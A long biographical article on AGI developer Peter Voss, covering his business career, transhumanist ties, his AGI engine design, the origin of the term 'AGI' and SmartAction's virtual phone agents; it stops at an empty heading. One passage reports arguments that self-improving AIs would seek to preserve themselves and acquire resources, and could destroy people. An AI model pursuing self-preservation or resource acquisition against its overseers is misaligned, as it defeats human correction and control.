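# Peter Voss: from software entrepreneur to developer of artificial general intelligence

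## Engineer, software founder and member of transhumanist circles

Peter Voss is a German-born engineer and entrepreneur who built a business-software company in South Africa in the 1980s and moved to the United States in 1995. Since about 2001 he has tried to build software that can learn as generally as a person does. He is the founder, chief executive and chief scientist of Aigo.ai, which sells chatbots to large call centres and also develops more general AI. He has held the post since December 2017, according to The Org's *Peter Voss*, an entry in an online directory of company staff.

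His goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and do the wide range of cognitive tasks a person can. Narrow AI handles one task or domain. Voss likes to cite Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer of the 1990s, which could not have played checkers. He regards a cognitive architecture, a designed system in which memory, learning, reasoning and action work together as parts of one mind, as the right route to AGI. Today's leading AI systems are based on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

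People now use the term AGI loosely. In September 2026, Nvidia head Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman said much the same of his company's model GPT-6 Astra. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man specified a definition or a test. Voss defines AGI by its ability to learn. In *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), he asked for a system that can acquire a very wide range of knowledge and skills by itself and improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed study. A program that starts with a lot of knowledge but can't keep learning would not meet this definition, which is why he later criticized LLMs.

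Almost everything on record about Voss before 1996 comes from Voss himself. The biographies on company, conference and podcast pages repeat one another, sometimes word for word, and he tells the same story more loosely in interviews. Contemporary records begin in 1996 with the archive of a mailing list. They document his ideas and public appearances, but not his South African business.

### From generators to business software

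Peter Voss was born in 1954, according to a promotional article in Programming Insider. He moved to South Africa at 12, which would be about 1966. According to *Peter Voss*, a profile on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist nonprofit, he started as a production electrician on diesel generating sets, worked his way up to test engineer and then became an electronics engineer. He designed and built large static inverters, which convert direct current into alternating current without moving parts. In 1979 he founded Electronic Designs, which built custom microprocessor-controlled systems for industry.

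The work led him to programming, and he soon had a second business selling computer systems to medium-sized companies. These "turnkey" systems came ready to use, with no assembly required. They ran Voss's own software on networks of microcomputers, according to the podcaster Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss [Part 2]*.

The main product was a package for enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that runs a company's daily business in one system, typically including accounting, purchasing, project management, regulatory compliance and the supply chain. The departments share their data, so when a clerk enters an order, the program can reduce the stock count, prompt the buyer to reorder, produce the invoice and post the sale to the accounts. With separate programs, someone would have to retype the same figures. The name ERP came into use only around 1990, so the biographies probably apply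 it to Voss's package in hindsight.

The company went public on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange in 1987 with about 400 staff. Voss sold it in 1992 or 1993 and moved to the United States in 1995. Lifeboat Foundation identifies the firm as Ohio Group, a name the other accounts don't give. A brief web search found no South African press coverage or stock-exchange record of the firm. That is weak evidence against the story, since much of what newspapers and exchanges printed in the 1980s never went online, but it means the listing, the head count and the sale are supported only by Voss's own account.

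### Where the biographies disagree

Podbean's *About Peter Voss*, an older version of the same profile from when Voss still ran his first AI company, gives a different starting date for the business-software firm than the newer version. Two shorter biographies, The Atlas Society's *Peter Voss* and CXOTalk's *Peter Voss, Aigo.ai*, give no calendar dates but do give the time the firm took to go public.

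| Biography | Firm begins | Listing | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podbean | A year after 1979 | 1987, "after 13 years" | 1992 |
| Lifeboat Foundation | Three years after 1979 | 1987, "after 13 years" | 1992 |
| Danaylov | When Voss was 25 | Seven years after the start | 1993 |
| The Atlas Society and CXOTalk | No date | Seven years after the start | No date |

The evidence best supports a firm that began in about 1980 and went public in 1987. The listing cannot have come thirteen years after the start, because that would put the start in 1974, when Voss was about twenty and five years away from founding his first company. Seven years fits, because it puts the start in 1980, and Voss, born in 1954, was 25 for part of 1979 or 1980. The same arithmetic counts against the newer profile's "three years later", which would leave only five years between the start and the listing.

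The thirteen years may refer to the sale, since they fit the span from Electronic Designs in 1979 to a sale in 1992. An editor shortening a longer text could easily have attached the figure to the wrong event. In an interview for an Intel podcast, Voss also described a single company, an electronics business that "turned into a software company" and grew from a garage to 400 people. If it was one company, 1979 is the natural year to count from.

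Similar reasoning does not settle the date of the sale, because thirteen years from 1979 gives 1992 and from 1980 gives 1993. The two profiles that give the earlier date share most of their sentences, so they count as one source. Danaylov writes that Voss sold "his interest in the company", so the firm could have changed hands in one year and Voss could have sold his stake the next.

The errors are small and don't make the career implausible. But they show that nobody checked these texts against documents, since the newer profile repeats the impossible "13 years" from the older one even though other details around it changed. Agreement among the biographies is therefore poor evidence that a claim is true.

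### The study years

Voss traces his interest in AI to dissatisfaction with the kind of product he had been selling. He told Intel that he was proud of the software, but that after he left his company it struck him that software "really is quite dumb", with no common sense and no ability to reason or learn as people do. The Atlas Society and CXOTalk attribute his interest to "the fragile nature of software".

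A conventional business program is fragile because it follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance, and it copes only with the cases the programmer foresaw. In other cases it fails or gives a wrong answer, since it does not understand what an invoice or a customer is. In a lecture in December 2005, Voss (2006) gave the example of the rule that one should never hurt another person. People who learn this rule also understand, without being told, that it has an exception for someone under attack. Conventional systems cannot infer such exceptions, which is why he called them "stupid and brittle". Writing more rules helps little, because each new rule has its own exceptions. Voss concluded that a program would have to acquire knowledge by learning and work out from context where that knowledge applies.

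The software problem had become a question about minds, so Voss read philosophy, psychology and computer science. In philosophy he studied epistemology, the theory of knowledge, to understand what an intelligent system acquires. In psychology he studied how children's thinking develops and how mental abilities are measured, a field called psychometrics. In computer science he was interested in programs that modify themselves, and in combining traditional AI engineering with "connectionist" methods, meaning neural networks that pick up patterns. Voss held that quick progress depended on all three fields, while many AI researchers of the period stayed within computer science.

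Voss told Intel that he spent a good deal of time on a project in South Africa to develop a test of people's cognitive profiles that would be free of Western cultural bias, and that he computerised the test himself. The work convinced him that the best single predictor of general intelligence is metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. On this view, people who automatically pick the mental technique that suits a problem tend to be intelligent in general. Voss gave no figures for the finding, so it is more useful for understanding where his ideas came from than as evidence of how intelligence works. He later made metacognition a requirement for any AGI.

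How long Voss studied depends on what is counted. He told Intel five years. According to the Podbean profile, he has been researching and developing AGI "since the early 1990's", which would mean nearly ten years of preparation before he founded Adaptive A.I. Inc. in December 2001. He had sold his old company eight or nine years before that, so both accounts fit if he read loosely after leaving the business, then studied intensively for five years in the later 1990s. The South African test suggests an early start, because he left the country in 1995, though he may have gone back for the project. The "20-year journey" in the CXOTalk biography also includes the years he spent building systems.

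### Objectivism and the Extropians

Voss read philosophy for ethics as well as for AI, and his main influence in ethics was Objectivism, the philosophy of the novelist Ayn Rand. Rand taught that reason is the only means to knowledge, that the proper aim of each person's morality is their own life and happiness, and that self-sacrifice is not a virtue. The newer profile describes Voss as "mainly sympathetic" and the older one as "largely sympathetic", so he seems to have had some reservations. He adopted the idea that people can derive ethics by reasoning, without appeal to religion or duty, and built on it a doctrine he calls Optimal Living, which aims at the greatest quantity and quality of life. Quantity here means length of life, and his interests include calorie restriction as a way to live longer and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later.

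That programme led him to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and restricted intelligence. Its optimistic, individualist form in the 1990s was Extropianism, centred on the Extropy Institute and its mailing list. On 27 August, Voss (1996) joined an argument on the list under the heading "AI at all costs". Another member, Stephen de Vries, had divided those who seek immortality into those who want to live on in their present minds and bodies and those who do not mind what becomes of the "I" so long as its descendants are better. De Vries belonged to the second group, professed loyalty to a "life force", and did not want to stand in the way of a superior artificial intelligence.

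Voss rejected the division. He replied that people in the first group want to transform their minds and bodies step by step while keeping their identity. He then accused de Vries of obscuring a plain case of self-sacrifice by using "I" in two senses. Voss said he would have to regard anyone who believed that he could be sacrificed to a life force "as extremely dangerous". He listed nature and progress alongside God, race and country as higher goods in whose name people demand such sacrifices. The argument is Rand's, and Voss was using it against fellow AI enthusiasts. He wanted superior machines for what they could do for living individuals, and rejected the idea that people should make way for them.

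The following month, Voss was due to speak at one of two events held by the Extropy Institute with the Institute for Optimal Living, which he announced in *EXI seminars in LA* (Voss, 1996). His talk, "How Ethics can Improve Your Life", was scheduled for the morning of 21 September at a library in Venice, Los Angeles. He promised "a radical new approach" called Personal Rational Ethics, with advice on how to re-program oneself and a warning that some common moral beliefs may be hazardous to health. A week later Max More, the philosopher who had co-founded the Extropy Institute, would lead a day-long workshop on "Dynamic Optimism". The announcement places Voss among the institute's teachers within about a year of his arrival in the country, though it does not prove that anyone came.

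He also wrote essays, including *Extropy NOW!*, *The Nature of Freewill* and *True Morality*. *Why Machines will become Hyper-Intelligent before Humans do* is the closest to his later work. Many transhumanists expected people to raise their own intelligence with implants or drugs, but Voss thought machines would get there first. In 2005 he argued that an AGI has the blueprints of its own design and can become a good enough programmer to improve them, while people have no blueprints for the brain and would find it very hard to connect new hardware to it. On this reasoning, anyone who wanted to make people cleverer or longer-lived should build AGI first and use it to work on the problem.

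Voss gave that lecture on 10 December 2005 in Melbourne Beach, Florida, at the First Annual Colloquium on the Law of Transhuman Persons. The host was the Terasem Movement, founded by the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt. Rothblatt, Dedon and colleagues (2006) published the lectures, including Voss's, in *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*. Voss told the lawyers that they had little to do. Once a system knew enough to study on its own, he expected a "firm take-off", a climb past human ability over months, and he thought neither courts nor legislatures could move that fast. He predicted that AGI would arrive in three to six years.

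Eliezer Yudkowsky also spoke that day. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that aimed to make sure any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to people. Voss recorded a filmed conversation, *Increased Intelligence, Improved Life*, for the institute's interview series, and spoke at its Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 8 and 9 September 2007. *The Singularity Summit 2007* (Modha, 2007) reproduced the announcement, in which the organisers promised 17 "leading thinkers".

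The best independent account of Voss in these circles is *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report on the summit by the science journalist Bailey (2007) for the magazine *Reason*. Before an audience of about 600, Voss predicted cheaper and safer products and an end to poverty in developing countries. He asked his listeners to imagine AIs equal to 100,000 scientists with doctorates working on ageing around the clock. He expected AGI "almost certainly in less than 10 years and quite likely in less than five". Voss was still working towards AGI after 2017, so by his own definition both forecasts were wrong. By 2014 Danaylov was listing Voss's "[revised] optimism" among the subjects of an interview with him.

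### Benefit and danger

Voss thinks AGI will probably benefit people. In the 2005 lecture he argued that the desires for life, liberty and power are products of evolution, so a designed mind would lack them unless someone put them in. He also held that honesty and integrity are by-products of rationality, so a machine that reasons better than people should also behave better, and could talk its owner out of a rash act. The danger he took seriously was human misuse. An AGI that is purely a tool is only as moral as its user, so Voss (2006) found a machine without a mind of its own "much more frightening".

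This put him at odds with the Singularity Institute. *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gave the background to the institute's guidelines, which recommended design features for a friendly AI. Voss responded with an essay, *SIAI's Guidelines for building "Friendly" AI*. Under the guidelines, engineers must work to make an AI friendly, whereas Voss said in the lecture that he saw little evidence that AGI would harm people unless someone designed it to. He was still discussing the subject in *Peter Voss, AGI Co-inventor and CEO at Aigo.ai*, a Metacast podcast episode dated 8 July 2024 about making AI smarter without harming humans. A search found no statement from him on AI risk dated 2025 or 2026.

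Yudkowsky's reply starts from a premise Voss shares. At the Florida colloquium, whose second set of lectures appeared in Sethe, Yudkowsky and Sega (2006), in *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, he argued that an AI has no nature until its programmers choose one. If a designed mind lacks the appetite for power that evolution gave people, it also lacks the sympathy evolution gave them. In a later exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky added that intelligence can serve almost any goal and that an AI could destroy people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it can use. Caplan, who was arguing the other side, conceded that AIs are not "automatically nice". At the 2007 summit, Bailey had heard the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argue that self-improving AIs would seek to preserve themselves and acquire resources because both help them achieve their other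 goals. If so, such drives can arise without evolution, which counters another of Voss's arguments.

Voss's argument works only if reason selects good goals as well as good means. Honesty usually benefits someone who depends on other people's trust, but a system far more capable than everyone around it might not need that trust. This objection does not undermine his fear of AGI in the wrong human hands, which most of his critics share.

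## Adaptive A.I. Inc. and the naming of AGI

By late 2001 Voss had finished his years of study and wanted to turn the theory into software. He announced a company in *Adaptive Intelligence Inc* (Voss, 2001), a mailing-list message of 10 December addressed to "Friends/ Futurist/ Thinkers". The company's name was tentative. He aimed to develop and sell an "effective (and probably also the first) general intelligence software engine", and was looking for staff, partners and investors. Programmers did not need AI experience, since the project covered new territory, but they had to be bright and highly motivated. He offered shares, part-time hours and the chance to work from home.

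Thirteen days later he was calling the firm Adaptive Artificial Intelligence Inc. It became known as Adaptive A.I. Inc., or a2i2. Deakin University's Applied Artificial Intelligence Institute in Australia, which is unrelated, also uses that abbreviation. In the second message, *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops* (Voss, 2001), he invited possible partners, employees and investors to one-day workshops in San Diego, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, where he would present his design and business plan.

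The company had little cash for salaries. A year after the founding, *Seeking additional team members for AGI project* (Voss, 2002) offered one or two full-time positions in Los Angeles, with pay "primarily in the form of equity and satisfaction". One of the few employees on record is Justin Corwin, a self-taught programmer who worked on the cognitive side of the system's behaviour. Lifeboat Foundation's *Justin Corwin* gives his title as "programmer and AI psychologist".

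By April 2005, a2i2 had spent more than three years on a proof of concept and was moving to full-scale development. An advertisement that month, *Job* (Dienes, 2005), sought a chief technical officer to hire and manage up to 20 to 30 engineers and scientists, though this was a plan and doesn't show how many people ever worked there. The company finished its first-generation engine in 2008, according to Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*, and then turned to a telephone product.

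### One network for everything the system learns

The fullest account of the design is *Essentials of general intelligence*, which Voss put online in August 2002 and Springer published in a 2007 book. Voss kept some algorithms secret, so readers can understand the system's structure from the paper but could not rebuild it.

The system senses and acts on its surroundings through software modules called probes. One probe might extract colour, size and position from an image, while another might move an object or produce speech. Engineers can add a new probe without rebuilding the rest of the system. Even a moderately complex scene holds far more detail than a computer can usefully process, so the system also has to control where its probes look and at what resolution.

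The system stores each observation in memory as a vector, a list with one number for each feature. A single network of nodes and links holds all the vectors and the behaviours the system has learned, with no separate database of facts or program for each skill. The network has no fixed layout. Voss took this idea from Growing Neural Gas, a method the computer scientist Bernd Fritzke published in 1995, in which a network adds nodes where the existing ones fit the data badly.

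Matching is fuzzy, so an observation need not equal a stored pattern exactly. Suppose the system has stored a red ball 10 units wide, with a tolerance of 2 units. If it then observes a red ball 11 units wide, it merges the two by a process Voss calls "nudging", presumably by shifting the stored width slightly towards 11. A ball 30 units wide falls outside the tolerance and becomes a new pattern. If several patterns fit, the system can pick the closest. It deletes patterns that turn out to be unimportant.

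Links between nodes record which patterns occurred together, in sequence or near each other in space. When the system recognises one pattern, activation spreads along the links and makes related patterns easier to recognise. A blurred shape beside a kennel would match "dog" more readily than "fox". The activation fades with time, and whatever is still active serves as short-term memory. Other links connect patterns to actions. A trainer can teach these links, or the system can find them by random exploration, and feedback then strengthens or weakens them.

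The last component is a "system probe" that monitors the system itself, a form of the metacognition that Voss had come to prize in people. The probe feeds settings that affect everything the system does, such as the learning rate and noise tolerance, into the network like readings from another sense. The network can then change these settings, which engineers often adjust by hand.

Voss described his main innovation as "the particular selection and integration of established technologies and prior insights". The prototype ran on one ordinary PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 MB of memory. Without any tuning for speed, it could process several complex patterns a second against a store of well over a million features. These figures measure speed and capacity, not how well the prototype learned.

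### Why animals came before language

Voss aimed first at the learning ability of higher primates or young children, and left language, formal logic and abstract thought for later. He cited genetics, the evolutionary timetable and developmental psychology as evidence that human minds differ only modestly in structure from those of higher animals. If so, most of the engineering work is in the part of the mind that people share with animals. He regarded language and logic as more elaborate forms of the same pattern processing, so he expected them to need no further basic functions, though he admitted that this was controversial.

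Voss also argued from his theory of knowledge that a concept gets its meaning from features someone has sensed in real things, so a machine that started with words would be manipulating symbols that meant nothing to it. He thought the machine's senses could be crude, however, and its world could be a simulation. He cited Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking, whose intelligence did not depend on a full set of senses or on movement, and dismissed robotics at that stage as "a costly sideshow".

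His later remarks about chimpanzees make the first argument harder to accept. In a podcast for Earley Information Science, Voss said that young chimpanzees are ahead of human children for a time, but that even one raised in a human family never passes a certain threshold, because it can't form abstract concepts. A complete artificial chimpanzee might therefore be stuck at the same threshold. Voss can answer that a small structural change removes the threshold, but the essay does not identify the change. LLMs have since learned fluent language and a good deal of formal reasoning mainly from text, without an animal stage. So the order Voss chose is not the only possible one, even if he is right that words alone give a machine no grounded meaning.

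### The security monitor

Voss proposed three tests in simulated two-dimensional worlds. In one, the system monitors a building's video screens and alarm panels and reports green for normal, yellow for a minor or familiar disturbance, or red for a major or unknown one.

In Voss's test, a system could learn to monitor a corridor at night, for example, without anyone writing rules about corridors. For a conventional monitor, a programmer might describe the corridor, list the permitted events and write a rule for each. Voss's system first scans the empty corridor at several resolutions and stores the results, with enough tolerance to cover small changes in the light. It answers green when the corridor matches what it has stored. A trainer then shows it some acceptable disturbances, such as a cleaner with a trolley, and teaches it to answer yellow to them. It answers red to everything else, so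 it needs no examples of red.

In normal operation the system scans at low resolution. When a moving shape appears, the scene no longer matches green, but at this resolution a cleaner and a burglar may look alike. The system has to learn to respond by adjusting its own probe to look in more detail. If the sharper image matches the trolley examples, the answer is yellow; otherwise it is red. To move the monitor to a factory, the owner would let it watch the factory for a while and show it new examples of yellow, without changing the code.

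The monitor's performance would depend heavily on its tolerances. If they were too wide, it would mistake a burglar for a cleaner, and if they were too narrow, every passing headlight would trigger a red alert. Voss wanted the system to tune such settings itself. A convincing test would have to rule out hidden help from engineers. Voss himself objected that when people select and format the data for a conventional AI program, some of the intelligence is theirs and not the software's. The same would be true of his monitor if someone designed its visual probe with corridors in mind.

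In the second test, a trainer would teach the system to steer an "eye" by voice command and to name at least a hundred objects. In the third, the system would explore a maze and learn to avoid immovable and harmful objects to reach hidden rewards. Voss conceded that other programs had done such things many times. A single engine that did all of them "without any task-specific programming or parameterization" would be new. The essay describes only planned tests and gives no scores, error rates or comparisons with other systems. When Voss advertised for staff that December, he still needed people to help design the test tasks, run them and analyse the results.

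### Cyc, Novamente and Shane Legg

Voss thought he had few competitors. He estimated, in what he admitted was a caricature, that 80% of people in AI do not believe in general intelligence, 80% of the rest think human-level AI is impossible or very distant, 80% of those left work on narrow projects for commercial or academic reasons, and 80% of the remainder have a poor theory, which leaves one person in 625.

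He and Shane Legg, a New Zealander who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote the comparison with other projects. Their example of the traditional approach was Cyc, in which Douglas Lenat's team was entering millions of common-sense facts into a database. Voss and Legg doubted that any number of facts would be enough, because Cyc had no mechanism for acquiring knowledge by itself. They also raised what philosophers call the symbol grounding problem, asking whether facts about cats and dogs mean anything to a computer that has never encountered an animal.

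The project closest to Voss and Legg's was Novamente, led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Novamente combined a network that spreads activation, much like the one in Voss's design, with explicit structures for logical, causal and spatial relations. Voss and Legg granted that these structures made its internal state easier to understand. They objected that a designer has to write the rules for handling them, so some of the system's knowledge does not come from experience and may fail in situations the designer did not foresee.

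Voss's own design also had this problem, since engineers could write behaviours into it with a configuration script before any learning began. In *New Novamente team members sought* (Goertzel, 2002), a message of 28 February, Goertzel had named Voss and Legg among the people whose thinking he respected, but judged Novamente to be "considerably further along". He had a team of eight, a 300-page design and about 20% of the system in code. He thought the design had changed so much in a year that nobody outside the team could assess it, not even veterans of his previous company, Webmind, who included Legg. Neither project had published results that could settle the argument.

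Legg was probably working for Voss when they wrote the comparison. Stackforce's *Shane Legg*, a copy of his career profile, lists him as a senior software engineer at "Adaptive Intelligence Inc." in Wellington, New Zealand, from January to October 2002. Voss first gave his company that name, he had advertised for programmers who could work remotely weeks before the job began, and the essay dates from those ten months. But Voss had already changed the company's name by January, and NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* describes Legg's former employer Adaptive Intelligence as a "big data firm", though that could be a journalist's guess from the name. It is still very unlikely that a second company with the same name employed Legg in the year he wrote with Voss.

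### Who coined "AGI"?

Voss presents himself as one of three people who coined the term AGI. His Lifeboat Foundation profile dates this to 2001, but he told Intel it was 2002. In the Earley podcast he said that the three were looking for a book title, and that "general" also alludes to *g*, psychologists' name for the general factor in intelligence tests. He named the other two as Goertzel and Legg in a 2017 blog post, which *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019) summarises.

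Goertzel credited Legg alone with the term in a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (Goertzel). In "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". He feared the title was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but soon decided it was better than the alternatives.

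He was less sure by 2020. In AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he said that "either Shane Legg or Peter Voss" had suggested the term in a private email discussion, and that perhaps both men think they invented it. He recalled that another contributor, Pei Wang, preferred "general artificial intelligence", the order the words take in Chinese. The group rejected it because of how the abbreviation GAI would sound in America.

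None of them used the phrase first. Goertzel acknowledged in both accounts that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used it in a 1997 article on the risks of future technology. Goertzel learned of the article only some years after choosing the title, so the group probably arrived at the phrase independently. The phrase was ten years old when the book came out, but Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) were right that they had named a field. They wrote in *Artificial general intelligence* that this body of work had had no name before and that "in this book we christen it".

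The private emails have not been published, but the dated messages narrow the possibilities. Voss used both "AGI" and "artificial general intelligence" in his workshop invitation of 23 December 2001, the earliest dated use found from any of the three men. Two months later Goertzel was still writing "Real AI". In August 2002 the introduction to Voss's essay gave the coming book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*.

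If the email discussion took place in 2002, as Goertzel remembered in 2011, Voss already had the term, and Legg may have been passing on a name he knew from work. But work on the book began in 2001, according to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, so Legg could have suggested the term that year, in time for Voss to adopt it by December. Goertzel's continued use of "Real AI" is slight evidence that the discussion took place in 2002, and so that Voss had the term first, though Goertzel may have kept using the old name out of habit after hearing the new one.

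"Co-coined" is a fair description of Voss if it means that he belonged to the small group who adopted the term in 2001 and 2002 and made it the name of a field. It is misleading if it suggests that he was the first to use the term, or that anyone has established which member of the group proposed it. Some accounts leave him out. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an IBM explainer (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), credits Goertzel with popularising the term at Legg's suggestion. It follows Goertzel's 2011 account and does not take the workshop invitation into account.

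## Smart Action and AGI Innovations

The engine that a2i2 finished in 2008 ran a prototype personal assistant. According to Voss, the company removed about two thirds of the assistant's abilities to turn it into a telephone product. Another company's software handled the phone line and turned the caller's speech into text, while a2i2's engine interpreted the text and chose the reply.

A new subsidiary, Smart Action Company (later SmartAction), sold the product from Playa del Rey in Los Angeles. The product was a virtual agent, software that holds a telephone or text conversation with a customer in place of a human agent. The usual way to automate calls was interactive voice response (IVR), in which callers press keys or say set words to move through a menu. In *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, an undated Emerj interview, Voss said that people hate getting a computer on the line and promised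 that with his they would "hate it less".

### A call to the school

One early project was an absence line for an elementary school near San Diego. David Kirsh, a professor of cognitive science at the University of California San Diego, wanted to detect outbreaks of disease, or even a biological attack, from the reasons children missed school. Symptoms are a more specific signal than the number of absences, because children also stay home for family trips and other reasons unrelated to illness. The principal, Richard Newman, said in KPBS's *School Absence Hotline Helps Track Sick Students* (2009) that if 12 students were out, he could now tell that two might have colds, three might have flu and one might be on vacation.

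Smart Action's agent had a long-term memory that carried over from one call to the next. According to HealthTechZone's *CDC Grant Recipient Picks SmartAction Virtual Agents* (2010), it identified parents and relatives by caller ID and kept the previous day's symptoms. If a mother called on Tuesday about a daughter who had also been absent on Monday, the agent could ask whether Monday's fever and sore throat had gone. An ordinary phone menu would treat this as a new call and ask for everything again.

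Short-term memory worked within a call. If the mother answers "She still has the fever", the agent has to connect "she" with the daughter and "the fever" with the symptom it has just mentioned. Voss said the system could work out such references by tracking the flow of the conversation. If the line went dead, the system would call back and resume in its previous "mental state". io9's *I’m Sorry, I Can’t Connect Your Call, Dave* relayed these claims from *New Scientist* in February 2009, along with Voss's admission that his creation fell far short of a human's abilities.

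At the end, the mother could add details in her own words, which the system recorded. The researchers received her answers by e-mail, in the university's database or on a web page where they could click to listen.

Long-term memory is the less impressive feature, since any competent programmer can make a hotline look up a phone number and retrieve the caller's earlier answers. Following free conversation is much harder, and neither HealthTechZone nor io9 gives an error rate for it.

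Accounts also differ on who funded the project. HealthTechZone describes a grant from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), while KPBS reports $200,000 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). An NIH grant record supports KPBS's account. It describes a telephone system at the same university for collecting the symptoms of absent schoolchildren, and lists a project period from September 2007 to August 2010 and $189,263 for fiscal year 2008. HealthTechZone may have named the CDC because Kirsh planned to present the findings there.

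KPBS does not mention Smart Action, and its reporter may have heard a different system. The November 2009 report describes a series of prerecorded questions. Four months later, Kirsh said he had turned to Smart Action after "a poor experience" with a conventional voice system. The report is therefore good independent evidence for the project, but not for the quality of Smart Action's agent.

### The business in April 2010 and after

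In April 2010 Voss said the company had about 20 clients, half of whose systems were still in development. Clients paid by the minute, at roughly 15–25% of the cost of a human call centre. Private and angel investors had put in about $10 million. All these figures came from Voss and the company.

One early customer, the telephone-system supplier Technology for Business Corporation, built the virtual agent into its own product for industries such as healthcare, hospitality and education, according to socalTECH's *Smart Action Signs Customer* (2009). In a press release about a trade-magazine award, SmartAction (2012) said the virtual agent cost about a quarter as much as live agents, the top of the range Voss had given earlier. The company also claimed "proven higher completion rates" but gave no numbers.

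By late 2015 SmartAction's clients included Hyundai and Royal Caribbean, and the business had grown by nearly 60% in a year, according to Tom Lewis, by then the chief executive, in AI Business' *How SmartAction is revolutionising Voice Self Service with IVA* (2015). He also said the system scored about the same as human agents in most of the company's customer-satisfaction surveys. A company's surveys of its own product are weak evidence. The client list is somewhat stronger evidence, since large firms would have little reason to keep a cheap system that drove customers away.

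### Founded in 2002, 2008 or 2009?

The Org lists Voss as starting at Smart Action in December 2008. D.A. Davidson (2024), the investment bank that later advised on the company's sale, gives 2009. Dallas Innovates' *Fort Worth’s SmartAction, Provider of AI‑Powered Virtual Agents to Contact Centers* also gives 2009 and adds that the firm began in a small apartment near Los Angeles. Lewis told AI Business that Voss founded the company in 2002 and that its product and first client came in 2009.

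These dates are consistent if they refer to different events. The year 2002 refers to a2i2, which Voss had announced in December 2001. Lewis linked SmartAction to that earlier work when the company appointed a new marketing chief, describing "an AI experiment back in 2002" that reached the market in 2009. Smart Action most likely became a separate company in December 2008. The trade press was already covering its first product by 12 January 2009, which makes a founding in 2009 unlikely. A company registration could settle the date.

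### New managers and a sale

Voss did not run Smart Action continuously from the start. In August 2009 socalTECH described the company as "headed by Richard Koffler", but Voss was chief executive by March 2010 and still held the post in January 2012. He ran the company until 2013, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. According to the Stevie Awards' *IVA*, the product's nomination for a business prize, Lewis joined that year and served as chief executive, with Voss as founder and chief scientist.

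The Org lists Voss as chief executive until December 2017. This is almost certainly wrong, because Lewis was giving interviews as chief executive two years earlier. Voss may have stayed on as chief scientist until then, and the directory may have given one end date for all his titles.

In February 2018 two private equity firms, Staley Capital and TVC Capital, led a recapitalization (a deal that rearranges a company's ownership and debt) of SmartAction (socalTECH, *SmartAction Finds Funding From Staley, TVC Capital*, 2018). The next month SmartAction (2018) reported $33 million in growth investment. According to the company, a further round in 2023 brought the total to $38 million, nearly four times what Voss had reported in 2010.

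In August 2020, SmartAction promoted its president, Gary Davis, to succeed Lewis (SmartAction, 2020). It was then serving more than 100 brands. Kyle Johnson took over in November 2022 (SmartAction, 2023) and was still in charge when Capacity, a St. Louis company that automates customer support, announced its purchase of SmartAction on 10 July 2024 in *AI-Powered Support Automation Platform Acquires CereProc and SmartAction* (2024). Capacity kept the terms confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the investors made money. By then, SmartAction's product was a platform called NOVA. Neither Capacity nor D.A. Davidson mentioned Voss or his engine in announcing the deal, and it is unknown how much of a2i2's technology NOVA still contained.

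### Why customers make AI narrower

Voss came to believe that paying customers push an AI company away from general intelligence. If a client wants an agent that books appointments, the company can improve its engine until it learns the job from examples, which may take years and may fail. Or an engineer can hard-code what the agent needs to know, such as the opening hours, the types of appointment and the questions to ask. The engineer writes the rules because the client is paying for a phone line that works. Voss told Emerj that hard-coding human knowledge in this way is "always quicker and cheaper" if the aim is good results.

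The next client wants to let callers track deliveries, and the company faces the same choice. After twenty such contracts, it has useful applications, but its engine learns no better than before.

Voss added that narrow applications remain more effective until an AI gets close to human level. If so, a company can't reach AGI through a series of small, profitable improvements, because a general engine will perform worse than a hand-coded one at every stage except the last. Someone has to fund the earlier stages without expecting a better product from them.

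He had been more hopeful in April 2010, when he expected client work to support AGI research with revenue and experience with real callers, and the research to produce a better engine for clients. He later said that selling the product had helped to validate his approach but had shifted the company's whole focus to solutions for particular customers. "Our AGI research was essentially halted," Futurism quoted him as saying.

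Lewis's description of the business in 2015 partly supports Voss. SmartAction could launch an application in four to six weeks, but its staff then met the client every week to adjust it for as long as the project lasted, which was a lot of manual work for each customer. Lewis also told AI Business that improvements to the core "Brain" reached all the applications, which served 12 industries, so the client work did improve a shared engine. His example of the engine's understanding was a caller who says "next Tuesday" while making an appointment. Understanding such a phrase is useful to a call centre, but it falls far short of the ability to learn new subjects that Voss wanted.

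The halt may also have had simpler causes. A young company with about ten unfinished client systems has few engineers to spare for research, whatever it sells, and Voss was managing it himself. He also had an interest in making his argument, because he had already set up a separate research company when he presented it to Emerj.

The pressure also doesn't affect every AI company equally. Developers of LLMs sell the same general model to customers with very different needs, and those sales help pay for research on the next one. They can do this because the model already handles many tasks well enough that customers don't have to write rules. Voss's argument is strongest for a company whose general engine still does worse than hand-written rules at what its customers need. Smart Action seems to have been in that position.

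### A lab without customers

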